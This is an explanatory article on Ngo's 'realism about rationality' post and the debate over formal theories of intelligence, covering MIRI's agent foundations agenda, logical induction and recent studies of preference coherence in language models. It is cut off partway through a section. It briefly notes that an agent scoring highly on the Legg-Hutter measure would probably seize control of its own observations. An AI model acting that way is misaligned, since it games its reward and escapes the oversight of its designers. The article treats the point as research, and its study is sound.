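# Realism about rationality: Richard Ngo's question and the dispute over formal theories of intelligence

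## The 2018 post and the research it questioned

Realism about rationality is the view that reasoning and intelligence obey simple, precise laws, much as moving bodies do. The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the view in a September 2018 post on the forum LessWrong. He did not hold it himself, but he thought it lay behind agent foundations, a kind of AI safety research that he doubted. Agent foundations seeks mathematical accounts of reasoning, decision and goals that would apply to agents in general. In 2018 it was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California.

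People who work on AI safety have argued about the phrase ever since, partly over its meaning. *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, has "something like" in its title because the parties don't even agree on what they disagree about. Ngo later redefined the claim, and in 2025 he said he now held something very close to the view he had criticised.

Ngo studied philosophy and computer science at Oxford. According to Foresight Institute's *Richard Ngo*, he has worked on the governance team at OpenAI and as a research engineer at Google DeepMind, on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work. He is now an independent researcher. According to MATS's profile *Richard Ngo*, he is currently interested in how subagents combine into larger agents.

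### What MIRI was looking for

MIRI released its research agenda in December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which referred readers to six supporting papers for more detail on the main problems. It later retitled the main paper to distinguish it from a second agenda it planned to pursue in parallel. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets three tasks for anyone building a machine smarter than people: making it pursue its goals reliably, specifying goals worth pursuing, and keeping it cooperative while they correct their own mistakes.

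They argued that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in such a machine. They cited a search program that had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant, and a more capable system could surprise its designers in worse ways.

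Soares and Fallenstein wanted a formal statement of the problem that an intelligent system solves, before anyone had a practical system to examine. They hoped to do for general intelligence what Claude Shannon had done for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution, which is to lay out the tree of all possible continuations and work backwards from the end. No computer can build the full tree, but a programmer who knows the idealised solution can say what a practical shortcut approximates, and so why it should work.

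Work on ideal agents usually starts from expected utility. A utility function U gives each possible outcome o a number for how much the agent prefers it, and the agent rates an action a by its probability-weighted average utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over all outcomes.

An expected utility maximiser chooses the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the idea of utility to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and the axioms behind the modern theory to von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. Early AI researchers then took rationality in this sense, rather than the imitation of human thought, as their working notion of intelligence.

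AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, adds an account of learning. It is a mathematical model of an agent that considers every environment a computer program could generate and gives more weight to the shorter programs. The agent discards programs that conflict with its observations and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the remaining ones. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it.

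Soares and Fallenstein found gaps in both AIXI and expected utility theory. AIXI stands outside the world it learns about and interacts with it only through an input and an output channel, whereas a real machine is a physical part of its world. To maximize expected utility, an agent must work out what would happen if it took actions it will not take, and no accepted theory explains how. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a deterministic program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed and defects, even though the copy must make the same move and both would do better by cooperating.

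By 2018 MIRI's research programme centred on these gaps. In *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Scott Garrabrant sorted the institute's work into five categories: models of a world that contains the modeller, decision theory, delegation to highly capable agents, conflict between the parts of a single system, and other work closer to machine learning. He forecast "modest" progress that year in the first two and "weak-to-modest" progress in the rest.

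Two months after Ngo's post, Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 update our new research directions*, restated the purpose of the research as "deconfusion", which lets people "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Solutions to these problems would not directly give anyone a way to build a safe AGI. He compared the aim to progress on infinity, which a student today can think about more clearly than the best mathematicians of 1700 could. One of his examples of progress was logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that improves over time with finite computation at each step. Soares called it a hint about how a machine might reason under uncertainty in mathematics, and only a partial answer.

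These two documents may set different standards. The 2014 agenda called for a formal understanding of why a system would behave well, which sounds like engineering based on exact theory. Deconfusion sounds closer to having the right concepts. Ngo's post was about how exact a theory of intelligence can be, so it applies more to the 2014 agenda.

### Momentum, fitness and nine ideas

Ngo began with three properties that people use to describe and predict things: momentum in physics, evolutionary fitness in biology and intelligence in AI. Momentum has precise equations. If a 2 kg trolley moving at 3 metres per second hits and sticks to a stationary 1 kg trolley, the two will move together at 2 metres per second, and only their masses and velocities matter. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits.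 Ngo did not attribute this to a gap in present knowledge. A thick coat helps in snow and harms in heat, and the effect of every other trait also depends on circumstances, so a full account would have to describe the organism's body, genes and surroundings almost completely.

In 2018, Richard Ngo used "realism about rationality" to mean the mindset that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. He listed nine ideas about mind and agency, knowledge, and ethics that this mindset makes seem natural.

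The realist finds it natural to think that a simple yet powerful theory describes intelligence, that there is an "ideal" decision theory, and that AGI will very likely be an agent. Ngo did not count AIXI as such a theory of intelligence. He considered it brute force, and compared citing it to offering physics as a simple and powerful description of biology.

The realist thinks the theory of what to believe rests on Turing machines, the standard abstract model of a computer, and on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The realist also thinks that a body of evidence determines an objectively correct degree of belief, even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. The theorem holds that two ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities and have common knowledge of each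 other's current ones cannot go on disagreeing.

The first idea about ethics is that morality is much like mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct. The next is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer and better. The realist supposes that this process of reflection has a reasonably definite result, which does not depend much on morally arbitrary choices about how to run it. Soares and Fallenstein were more guarded in MIRI's own agenda. They mention Nick Bostrom's similar idea of having a system work out what its operators would conclude with more information and time, and they consider the difficulties largely philosophical.

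The ninth idea is that contradictory beliefs or values are really bad, even where they lead to no clear harm. The usual argument against contradictory beliefs is the Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the person taking them but together guarantee a loss. Someone who gives a 60 per cent chance to rain and also 60 per cent to no rain will pay 60 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains and another 60 pence for one that pays £1 if it doesn't, and will lose 20 pence whatever the weather. Similarly, in a money pump, someone with circular preferences pays a little for each of a series of swaps and ends up with the original item. Ngo had in mind people who are already good at avoiding such traps, but who still have something wrong with them on the realist view.

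Ngo did not claim that all nine ideas are false, or that people with the mindset hold them dogmatically. Based on the historical record, he was "quite optimistic" about using mathematics to describe things in general. He lowered that expectation only for intelligent thought, where a realist would raise it.

### Messy minds and contradictory morals

Ngo acknowledged that the post explains his position more than it defends it. His main evidence was that intelligence is messy wherever anyone has looked, including in human and animal brains, human concepts and inferences, and artificial neural networks, which were then the closest copy of natural intelligence. He also considered the objection that people succeed in many domains for which evolution never prepared them, which suggests some general principle at work. He replied that an animal can also thrive in a new environment, but this doesn't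 make fitness any easier to formalise.

This evidence describes only the particular minds we can observe, and any of them could be messy even if a clean theory covered minds in general. Ngo's analogy with the thriving animal blocks one argument for such a theory, but it does not show that no such theory exists.

Treating a person as a consistent agent with beliefs and goals works well enough in daily life. Ngo asked how well that model would work for a far more intelligent agent, or as the basis of a moral theory. It might be like Newtonian physics, which approximates relativity well except in extreme cases. Or it might be like a caveman's intuitions about motion, applied to outer space.

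A conversation about morality prompted the post. Ngo told a friend that evolution had left people with a jumble of moral intuitions, so some contradictions among them were acceptable. The friend compared this to adopting as an axiom the intuition that 51 is prime, when it is 3 × 17. Ngo thought moral preferences were closer to tastes in food, which a person might also want to be consistent, but could leave inconsistent if the tastes were strong enough. The friend then said that the contradiction would break the thinking of a version of Ngo with a vastly larger brain. Ngo disagreed. He thought that a much smarter agent could still be "weirdly modular", as humans are, so describing it as having "beliefs" would remain a rough approximation, and that there might be no canonical way to scale him up.

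That last suggestion is a stronger objection to the realist's list than the appeal to messy brains. If several equally good procedures turn a person into a wiser version, and the wiser versions want different things, then coherent extrapolated volition has no single answer. Ngo presented this as plausible but did not argue for it at length.

### Is fitness so unlike momentum?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, argued in the comments that Ngo was wrong about biology. Kosoy wrote that fitness is the expected number of descendants of an organism or gene, so anyone who can say what a descendant is can define it. Biologists routinely study evolution with mathematical models. Another commenter, Daniel Filan, pointed to the Price equation, which relates fitness to the change in a trait from one generation to the next.

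A small example shows how much the equation delivers. Let z be the value of some trait and w the number of offspring, and assume that offspring inherit the trait exactly. Then

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w,

where the covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the average of w times the average of z. Suppose that half of a population has trait 0 and leaves 2 offspring each, while the other half has trait 1 and leaves 4 each. The mean trait is 1/2 and the mean number of offspring is 3. The average of w × z is 2, so the covariance is 2 − 3/2 = 1/2. Dividing by 3 gives a change of 1/6, and the mean trait rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A direct count agrees: 100 parents leave 300 offspring, of whom 200 have trait 1.

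The result is exact, and it holds whether the organisms are beetles or bacteria. To that extent, Kosoy and Filan are right that fitness belongs to a precise theory. But the equation takes the numbers 2 and 4 as inputs, so it can't explain why one type has four offspring. To find out, a biologist would have to study the organisms and their environment.

Ngo replied to Kosoy that one can equally define intelligence as expected performance on a broad suite of tasks. But he had wanted a model of how fitness or intelligence "can or should actually work", and a measure of success does not provide one. Kosoy answered that an abstract theory of evolution was still possible, that evolutionary game theory was one part of it, and that the quirks of particular species fell outside its scope.

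Even defining fitness takes more care than Kosoy's comment suggests. Suppose one type always leaves 2 offspring per parent, and another leaves 3 in good years and 1 in bad years. Over one good year and one bad year, both average 2, but the first type multiplies by 4 and the second by only 3. Pence and Ramsey, in *A New Foundation for the Propensity Interpretation of Fitness*, argue that several well-known counterexamples count only against the traditional expected-offspring formula, and they offer a replacement that avoids them. Better mathematics may well fix the definition, then, but a better definition would not explain why an organism has the fitness it does.

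MIRI's agenda includes both measures of success and accounts of how to achieve it. Soares and Fallenstein give a preliminary example of what they wanted, a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that scores an agent by how well it can maximise reward across environments. The formula measures success, as a count of descendants does, but they thought it flawed because a high scorer would probably seize control of its own observations. In their chess example, the programmer needs the game tree as well as a definition of checkmate. Ngo could have accepted that standard, but he doubted whether general intelligence has anything that corresponds to the tree.

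### An earlier form of the question

A note on Ngo's post credits an earlier discussion of the idea, under the name "the intelligibility of intelligence", which he did not know about when he wrote the post. In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a short report from MIRI, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) ask how far efficient algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as in physics, and how far they must be a collection of special-case solutions. For the first possibility they cite John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins" and similar quantities of other physicists before the engineering began. For the second they cite the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who likened the mind to a Swiss army knife.

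Salamon and colleagues wanted to know how intelligible intelligence is so they could forecast AI progress. If it is highly intelligible, they thought, human-level AI should come from a conceptual breakthrough, with little warning, and progress beyond that level may be sudden. It might also be possible to understand a very powerful system well enough to show that it is safe, and a similar hope lies behind MIRI's agenda. If intelligence is a collection of many tricks, they expected gradual progress through opaque systems too complicated for proofs.

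Their theoretical considerations support different conclusions. Some learning algorithms will eventually predict any computable source of data as well as any computable rival, and they fit into 100 lines of Python, but they need infinite computing power. It is still unknown whether an efficient general learner would be as simple. The "no free lunch" theorems show that one learner can beat another only if its guesses suit the world it is in, so general intelligence can exist only if the world has pervasive regularities. A theorem of Manuel Blum's limits any general method for speeding up computation, which suggests that some physical processes may be impossible to predict faster than they unfold.

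They found more encouraging evidence in animals. Brain size correlates with intelligence within humans, within rats and across species. If intelligence were a collection of tricks, a larger brain should help no more than blank pages help someone who is missing half of a telephone directory. Complex learning also evolved separately in crows, parrots, elephants, primates, and octopuses and their relatives, so it cannot be very hard to reach from a simple nervous system. But people are far better at seeing and finding their way than at long mental arithmetic, as one would expect if they solve new problems by adapting old, specialised abilities. The evidence from human culture and from AI research up to 2010 was also mixed, since general methods and special tricks had both contributed.

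Salamon and colleagues concluded that the evidence weakly favours intelligibility, and called it extremely preliminary. The findings on brain size deserve particular caution because they indicate that more of the same tissue brings more ability, which someone could establish without knowing what the tissue does. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, on the If Anyone Builds It website that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues more firmly that intelligence is intelligible in principle. It holds that this is not an especially hard call, but concedes that today's AI is closer to alchemy than to chemistry.

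## What the claim means after the 2018 LessWrong Review

People started using Ngo's phrase before they agreed on what it meant. They discussed its meaning again during LessWrong's first annual Review, in which users nominated, reviewed and voted on posts from 2018, all more than a year old by then. The organisers wanted to learn what the community thought of these posts, reward their authors over the longer term and choose material for a book.

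The people who nominated Ngo's post liked having a short name for the idea. One called it a common crux between themselves and people at MIRI, meaning a belief that, if it changed, would change one's mind on the disputed question. This nominator found it far easier to say "realism about rationality" than to keep debating whether everything approximates AIXI. Another said the post named a way of thinking they naturally fell into and raised the possibility that it was mistaken. The second nominator also wished Ngo had defined it more precisely.

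According to *Bounty offered for Analysis of the Results*, 59 of the 430 eligible users voted, and Ngo's post finished joint 55th of 75 with a score of 25. The winner, with 209, was *Embedded Agents* by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, which introduces the research that Ngo doubted. Each voter had 500 points to allocate, and strong votes used disproportionately more of them than weak ones. One person used 465 points on a vote of −30 against Ngo's post, while another gave it +18. Without those two votes, it would have scored 37 and come about 46th. The organisers trusted the ranking only to within about ten places, so the result is weak evidence of what most readers thought.

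### Demski's review

Demski, then a researcher at MIRI, wrote that he didn't like the post. He agreed that there was "something kind of like rationality realism", but thought that Ngo had failed to identify it and ended up with a straw man. He was unsure what "realism" meant. He suspected that even a strongly anti-realist view of rationality would hardly change how important he thought MIRI's research was.

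Demski accepted Ngo's description of fitness and took it further. Each organism starts from a slightly different place, nearer to some food sources than to others, so natural selection works by slightly different criteria for each one. Strictly speaking, then, an organism's fitness function does not exist. But he thought that he and others around MIRI saw rationality as closer to fitness than to momentum, and that their case for studying rationality did not depend much on which of the two it resembled.

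Demski's reason was that biologists need the concept of fitness however exact it is. Before Darwin, naturalists could see similarities between animals but had no theory to explain them. Demski compared MIRI's position to telling these naturalists that "biologists should want to invent evolution", and its critics' position to telling them that they don't need to know about it. He concluded that realism matters to someone who wants to know what kind of object a theory of rationality is, but much less to someone deciding whether to look for one. If Ngo's post had persuaded many people that realism was an important crux, it might have made the discussion worse.

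Demski's argument counts against the 2018 post, which linked doubt about realism to doubt about agent foundations. A theory can be well worth having even if it is less exact than mechanics. But the analogy with evolution assumes that there is a similar theory for minds, and the usefulness of evolutionary theory to biologists is not evidence that there is one.

It is also unclear how far Demski spoke for MIRI. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky recommends "law thinking", which seems to imply that intelligence can have laws, as momentum does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated the review with Demski at length, thought Demski was less of a realist than others at MIRI. Demski replied that some of them seemed even less realist than he was. He had been trying to break the idea of agency into parts that were "less fake", and only Garrabrant had pushed back.

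The comparison with fitness also caused trouble, because people disagreed about how exact a theory of fitness is. Evolutionary models are mathematical, but they often assume perfectly separate generations and perfectly random mating. Demski had models like these in mind. Shah and Daniel Filan had imagined that, if realism were false, a theory of rationality could be no more precise than a theory of liberalism or of why England industrialised first. Demski suggested that contrasting momentum with the bystander effect, a finding in social psychology, would have been closer to the real disagreement. Filan had earlier welcomed the post but decided that it no longer served its purpose, partly because he, Shah and Demski had spent so long arguing with different meanings in mind.

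Demski found another ambiguity in the idea of modelling agency exactly. It could mean knowing how to build an agent from the ground up, even out of pasta and rubber bands. He believed that people would eventually understand rationality that well. It could also mean predicting in broad strokes what an agent will do before anyone builds or runs it. He expected a theory for making such predictions to be much more approximate, since nobody can be sure what a learning system will learn in a complicated setting. He could see how Ngo might take a confident claim about building agents as an equally confident claim about predicting them. Issa Rice's wiki interprets Demski as holding that knowing how to build agents would help people predict them, even if the predictions stayed imprecise.

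### How a thing functions and what it is

Ngo found the review helpful. In his reply, he distinguished understanding how something functions from understanding its nature, and said his original post had blurred the two.

Studying how fitness works means studying what hearts, nerves and other parts contribute to the survival and reproduction of actual organisms. Some of this work generalises, and some is mathematical. Ngo thought, for example, that graph theory might help in finding the best way to wire up nerves. But the work stays close to concrete cases. The equivalent for intelligence would be a mixture of cognitive science and machine learning.

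Understanding the nature of fitness means replacing a vague idea with a more exact or complete one. Before Darwin, people might have thought of fitness as, at most, the number and quality of an organism's offspring. Evolutionary theory made the idea more specific and connected it mathematically to other quantities, such as how common a gene is in a population.

Ngo used electricity to illustrate the distinction because momentum is a poor example of it. Someone who knows nothing about electrons can still learn that voltage equals current times resistance, and calculate that a 12-volt battery will drive 2 amperes through a resistance of 6 ohms. This is lawlike knowledge of how electricity functions. The discovery that the current in a wire is a flow of electrons revealed its nature, and let physicists explain cases that are puzzling if they consider only circuits. For instance, a diode lets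 current pass easily in only one direction because of how electrons behave inside the material. Ngo concluded that people can learn a great deal about how a thing functions without knowing what it is, but need to know its nature to understand it really well.

Ngo had previously thought MIRI wanted to know how intelligence works. After the review, he thought it was trying to find out what intelligence is first, and he said this made Demski's objection much more reasonable. He still disagreed about the method, because he thought studying how intelligence works was the best way to find out what it is, whereas MIRI seemed to him to study mostly what happens as intelligence increases without limit.

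### Perfect fitness and perfect rationality

Reasoning about extreme cases has worked in physics, where Einstein used thought experiments about very high speeds to develop relativity. Ngo asked whether biologists could have discovered evolution the same way, starting from a rough idea of fitness and imagining organisms that lived arbitrarily long or had arbitrarily many children. He wasn't sure. Thomas Malthus did something similar when he considered how populations grow over long periods, but the main insights arguably came from observing particular plants and animals.

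Ngo did not think that the extreme cases of fitness made sense, even given evolutionary theory. Biologists can say that one type of beetle is fitter than another in a given wood, but a perfectly fit beetle is harder to make sense of. If its descendants multiplied without limit, they would eat all the food and crowd the wood, destroying the environment in which they counted as fit. A different wood would also favour a different beetle. Fitness is useful for comparisons within a normal range, but those comparisons do not lead towards any obvious endpoint. Ngo said that he was "not a realist about 'perfect fitness'", although he had no objection to fitness itself.

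The ratio x/y has no single limit as both numbers grow forever, because the result depends on how they grow. If x and y stay equal, the ratio stays at 1, and if x is always twice y, it stays at 2. The ratio is still well defined at every step. Ngo's earlier suggestion that there might be no canonical way to scale him up has the same structure.

He ended with two hypotheses to replace the single mindset of 2018:

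- **The intelligibility of intelligence** concerns how lawlike the best description of how intelligence functions will turn out to be.
- **Realism about rationality** concerns how well defined intelligence is in the limit, which Ngo calls "perfect rationality". The standard is the best understanding of the nature of intelligence that anyone will ever reach, so gaps in today's theories do not by themselves refute it.

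Ngo chose the word "rationality" because people usually assume that perfect rationality exists, whereas they can call one person more intelligent than another without assuming that perfect intelligence exists.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. Electricity behaves in a lawlike way, but nobody supposes there is such a thing as perfect electricity. Conversely, the game tree in chess defines perfect play exactly, yet the best description of how a strong human player chooses moves may be a long, untidy list of habits. The messiness of brains is therefore mainly an argument against intelligibility. To argue against realism in the new sense, a critic has to show that the ideal itself breaks down.

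In a note added to the original post in 2020, Ngo recommends this reply as the better summary of what he had meant. The reply describes the core disagreement as how much people can expect to learn about the AGIs they are worried about from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. That question is separate from whether the limiting case is well defined. Perfect play in chess, for example, is well defined, but knowing that it exists doesn't help a spectator predict which mistakes a particular player will make.

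### Reasoners with limited computing power

Demski shared some of Ngo's doubt about perfect rationality, and had recently been writing about "partial agency", which moves away from the ideal agent. He also thought that agent foundations might have placed too much emphasis on the limit. But he strongly disagreed with Ngo that logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, was a study of that limit.

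Logical induction addresses a problem that arises only for reasoners with limited computing power. The definition of π determines whether a particular distant digit is a 7, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner, who sees every logical consequence at once, must give that claim a probability of either 0 or 1. A real reasoner who has not calculated the digit would sensibly say about 10 per cent, but standard probability theory does not explain why that answer is good.

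Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published the method in 2016. It uses an imaginary market in which a share in a mathematical statement pays £1 if the statement is true, so the share's price acts as a probability. The traders are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program could carry out. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. This relaxes the Dutch book test, which counts any exploitative set of bets, however much computation it took to find. A logical inductor can be inconsistent for a while, provided that no fast trader can keep profiting from its mistakes. If traders can find no pattern in the distant digits of π, the price of a share in the statement that one of those digits is 7 will approach 10p.

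For Demski, the important change was treating rationality as a matter of how a reasoner improves, rather than as an ideal state for it to approach. He saw the same concern in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. In his account, agent foundations researchers had inherited the idea of perfect rationality from Bayesian decision theory and were trying to take it apart and fit it into the physical world.

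He conceded that the approach was still "to start with idealized rationality and try to drag it down to Earth". Logical induction needs massive computing power, and some of MIRI's other models need an infinite amount. Logical induction has features that support each side. The reasoner does only a finite amount of work at each step, as Demski stressed, but the main theorems describe what happens eventually and do not guarantee good answers within a useful time.

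Ngo liked the point about embedded agency but doubted that anyone should start at the top and work down. He argued that this approach will not get far if the starting point is incoherent. His example was AIXItl, a version of AIXI that caps the length and running time of the programs it considers. He thought that if AIXI is not useful to study, AIXItl probably isn't either. He added that he knew almost nothing about AIXItl and had not yet made the argument thoroughly.

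Demski defended Bayesian decision theory. Probability helps statisticians in exact work and other people in looser ways, and someone facing a gamble can often do well by treating money as utility and choosing the option with the highest expected value. AIXI adds a way of measuring simplicity, which he thought had also been fruitful. He did not defend AIXItl, which he compared to forcing "an uncomputable peg into a computable hole".

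He acknowledged that maximising expected money sometimes serves people badly, and mentioned Kelly betting as an alternative. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly at even odds with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Staking everything maximises the expected amount of money, multiplying it by 1.2 each round. After ten rounds, however, the gambler has a 0.6 per cent chance of holding 1,024 times the original sum and a 99.4 per cent chance of holding nothing. The Kelly rule is to stake 20 per cent of the current sum each time, which gives the fastest growth in the long run. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is the logarithm of money would choose the same stake. Expected utility theory can therefore handle the case, but only once someone has chosen a suitable utility function.

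These examples show that Bayesian decision theory is a useful place to start. They are weaker evidence that perfect rationality is well defined, because fitness is also useful in ordinary cases but, on Ngo's view, fails in the limit. Logical induction is better evidence for Demski's view, because the researchers began with an ideal that no real reasoner could meet and ended with a standard that a computable reasoner can meet.

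### Whether anyone ought to be rational

Ngo modelled his phrase on "moral realism", so readers may confuse it with a different view also called "realism". *Realism and Rationality* (Garfinkel, 2019) uses the word roughly as some philosophers do, for the view that there are things people should do or think. Anti-realists deny that there are any.

Garfinkel observed that many members of the community around LessWrong call themselves anti-realists, which he found hard to reconcile with their other views. They tend to think that updating beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximising the expected satisfaction of one's desires are correct, not just habits they like. They also argue about which decision theory is right. If there are no facts about what anyone should do, no decision theory is right, and Garfinkel compared their interest in the debate to an atheist's eager interest in arguments about which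 god is the true one. He was sympathetic to realism but would not necessarily call himself a realist, since he found the idea of a "should-ness" property suspicious.

Someone can accept realism in Ngo's sense and reject it in Garfinkel's by holding that perfect rationality is as definite as perfect chess but that no fact obliges anyone to aim for it. Conversely, there could be facts about what each person should do in each situation without any single ideal reasoner behind them. Garfinkel noted that writers in the community often switch between treating a decision theory as a claim about what people should do and as an algorithm to run. Ngo's redefined hypothesis is closer to the question about algorithms.

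### Measuring consistency in AI models

Researchers can now compare language models of different ability to see whether the stronger ones behave more like consistent expected utility maximisers. Neither Ngo nor Demski had a series of increasingly intelligent systems to examine.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They took 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes and repeatedly asked models which of two they would prefer. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for random variation, and checked how well these utilities predicted the models' choices. More capable models had more consistent preferences. They were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the largest models such cycles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time. They also offered the models lotteries over outcomes. In the stronger models, the utility of a lottery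 was closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

The main objection is that a choice between two sentences may reveal little about how a model acts. The model has to choose even where it might have no preference, and a model that has learned which outcomes people generally consider better could rank them consistently without pursuing any of them. A related difficulty, which Shah had raised in a 2018 essay that came 13th in the Review, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if the function can be complicated enough. Mazeika and colleagues avoid the trivial version of this problem by fixing the list of outcomes in advance, but their result then applies only to that list.

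Alexander Hägele and colleagues obtained a less encouraging result for realism in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026). They wanted to know whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by acting erratically. They ran models many times on the same tasks, including science questions and programming problems, and divided the error into bias, which is the same from run to run, and variance, which is not:

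incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its errors are entirely erratic. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent than smaller ones.

This measure can rise even when variance falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which gives it an incoherence of 0.25. A larger model with 0.05 of each has an incoherence of 0.5, although its variance is half as large and its total error is 0.10 instead of 0.40. The score measures the share of error that comes from variance, so a model that rarely errs could still have a high one.

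Both studies can be right, since a model can have a stable ranking of outcomes and still make erratic mistakes on a long task. Both are relevant to the redefined claim, but neither settles it. If stronger models kept becoming less consistent in what they pursue, the idea of a perfectly rational limit would look less plausible. A steady rise in consistency would support the realist's view, but it would not show that there is a single ideal at that limit, because different ways of scaling up a model might still lead to different results.

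## Whether a simple theory of intelligence should exist

Tests on particular models can't settle whether minds in general obey simple laws. Vanessa Kosoy argued from general principles that a simple theory of intelligence should exist, first in the 2018 comments and again during the Review. This argument mainly answers Ngo, who had doubted that there was such a theory to find. According to Issa Rice's wiki, Shah instead thought that having one wouldn't help anyone align an AGI.

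### From physics to rationality

Kosoy noted that mathematics and fundamental physics have crisp concepts and short theories, and that theories become messier as one moves through the physics of materials to biology, psychology and economics. She thought this was because each field in that sequence covers a smaller part of the world than the one before, and its theory has to include the information that picks out that part. A general theory of planets should therefore be simpler than a full description of the Earth, and a theory of atomic matter should be simpler still. Similarly, a few words can describe the set of all ten-digit numbers, but most of its members have no description much shorter than their ten digits.

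Kosoy compared the human brain to Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all the planets in the universe. She expected a fairly simple theory of planetary physics to show which shapes of continent are possible and which are likely, though nobody expects a simple equation for Africa's coastline. The brain's details similarly reflect the limits of biological hardware, the environment in which people evolved, and accident. A theory of intelligence would cover all possible minds, so the messiness of the human brain is not evidence against such a theory.

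The next premise is that rationality is in some sense more fundamental than physics. Physicists must know how to form correct beliefs before they can find the right theory of physics, and a theory of rationality would describe how to form correct beliefs about anything. One commenter objected that physics is all there is, and that everything else is a model of it. Kosoy replied that physics is also a set of models. Occam's razor, the rule that people should prefer simpler theories, applies to models and not to the world. She concluded that if more fundamental theories are simpler, and rationality is at least as fundamental as physics, then the basic theory of rationality should be simple.

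Kosoy pictured this theory as the ground floor of a tower. AIXI belongs there, as does Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which AIXI uses. But she thought some limits on computing power belong there too, provided they don't depend on the kind of computer. Her example was polynomial time, which means that the number of steps a method takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

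A simple machine with one tape needs about n²/2 steps to check whether a word of n letters reads the same backwards, because it must keep moving between the two ends. A machine with a second tape can copy the word and finish in a few times n steps. For a word of 1,000 letters, that is half a million steps against a few thousand. The exact count depends on the machine, but the broad category, polynomial time, stays the same. Kosoy therefore put exact counts on a higher and messier level, and added further levels for an AI's hardware, sensors, goals and surroundings.

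Even the limits of computation may depend on physics. A commenter pointed out that Turing's limits rest on assumptions, and that strange physics might allow machines to exceed them. Kosoy answered that nobody could verify such a machine. No ordinary computer can always work out whether a given program will ever stop. If a box were said to do this, she argued, no series of ordinary tests could be relied on to bring a buyer ever closer to the truth about whether it was genuine. Another commenter thought that enough successful tests would make it reasonable to believe in the box, and regarded Turing's limits as partly an empirical claim about what physics permits. On that view, a theory of rationality would depend partly on physics, although it could still be simple.

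### Tic-tac-toe and intuition

Ngo found this argument somewhat persuasive, but thought it came closer to restating the disagreement than to resolving it. In his view, intelligence need not be simple or fundamental just because it allows people to understand physics. Mathematics, for example, allows people to analyse tic-tac-toe but is much more complex than tic-tac-toe. He expected Kosoy to find this reply unsatisfactory.

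The example shows the weakest step in Kosoy's argument. People may need rationality to discover physics, but a tool can be more complicated than the thing they use it on. Another commenter, who sided with Ngo, accepted that rationality might be "fundamental" in some sense but denied that it must have a simple core. Kosoy could reply that the usual axioms of mathematics fit on a page, even though infinitely many theorems follow from them. Tic-tac-toe is simpler than mathematics as a whole, but not clearly simpler than those axioms.

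Ngo also argued that most human reasoning is unlike mathematical proof. People link vague concepts and recognise useful patterns, and nobody was close to formalising how they do it. Kosoy thought he was confusing a process with the thoughts it produces. Mathematicians can understand a learning algorithm perfectly even though the algorithm contains no description of itself, and people might likewise reason by a precise mathematical procedure without being aware of any mathematics. Ngo agreed that this was possible, but still took the failure to formalise the main part of human reasoning as some evidence that it can't be done. He suspected that people who treat proofs as typical reasoning give this evidence too little weight.

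He did see some evidence for realism in computational learning theory, the mathematics of when a learner's success on known examples will carry over to new ones. Kosoy conceded that she couldn't prove an abstract theory of intelligence was possible without producing one.

Her argument makes it plausible that a short theory could cover all minds, but not that the theory would explain much. "All ten-digit numbers" is a short description because it leaves out everything that distinguishes one number from another. For a similar reason, Ngo had declined to count AIXI as a simple and powerful theory.

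### Algorithms that get messier as they improve

One commenter had shared Kosoy's view until Ngo's post caused "a crisis of faith". The commenter accepted that an animal brain solving an animal's problems would be messy, but said that a computer solving a clean mathematical problem can be just as messy, because "algorithms don't get simpler as they get better". For example, the usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n³ steps. Faster methods take about n^2.8 or n^2.4 steps, and the faster they are, the more complicated they get.

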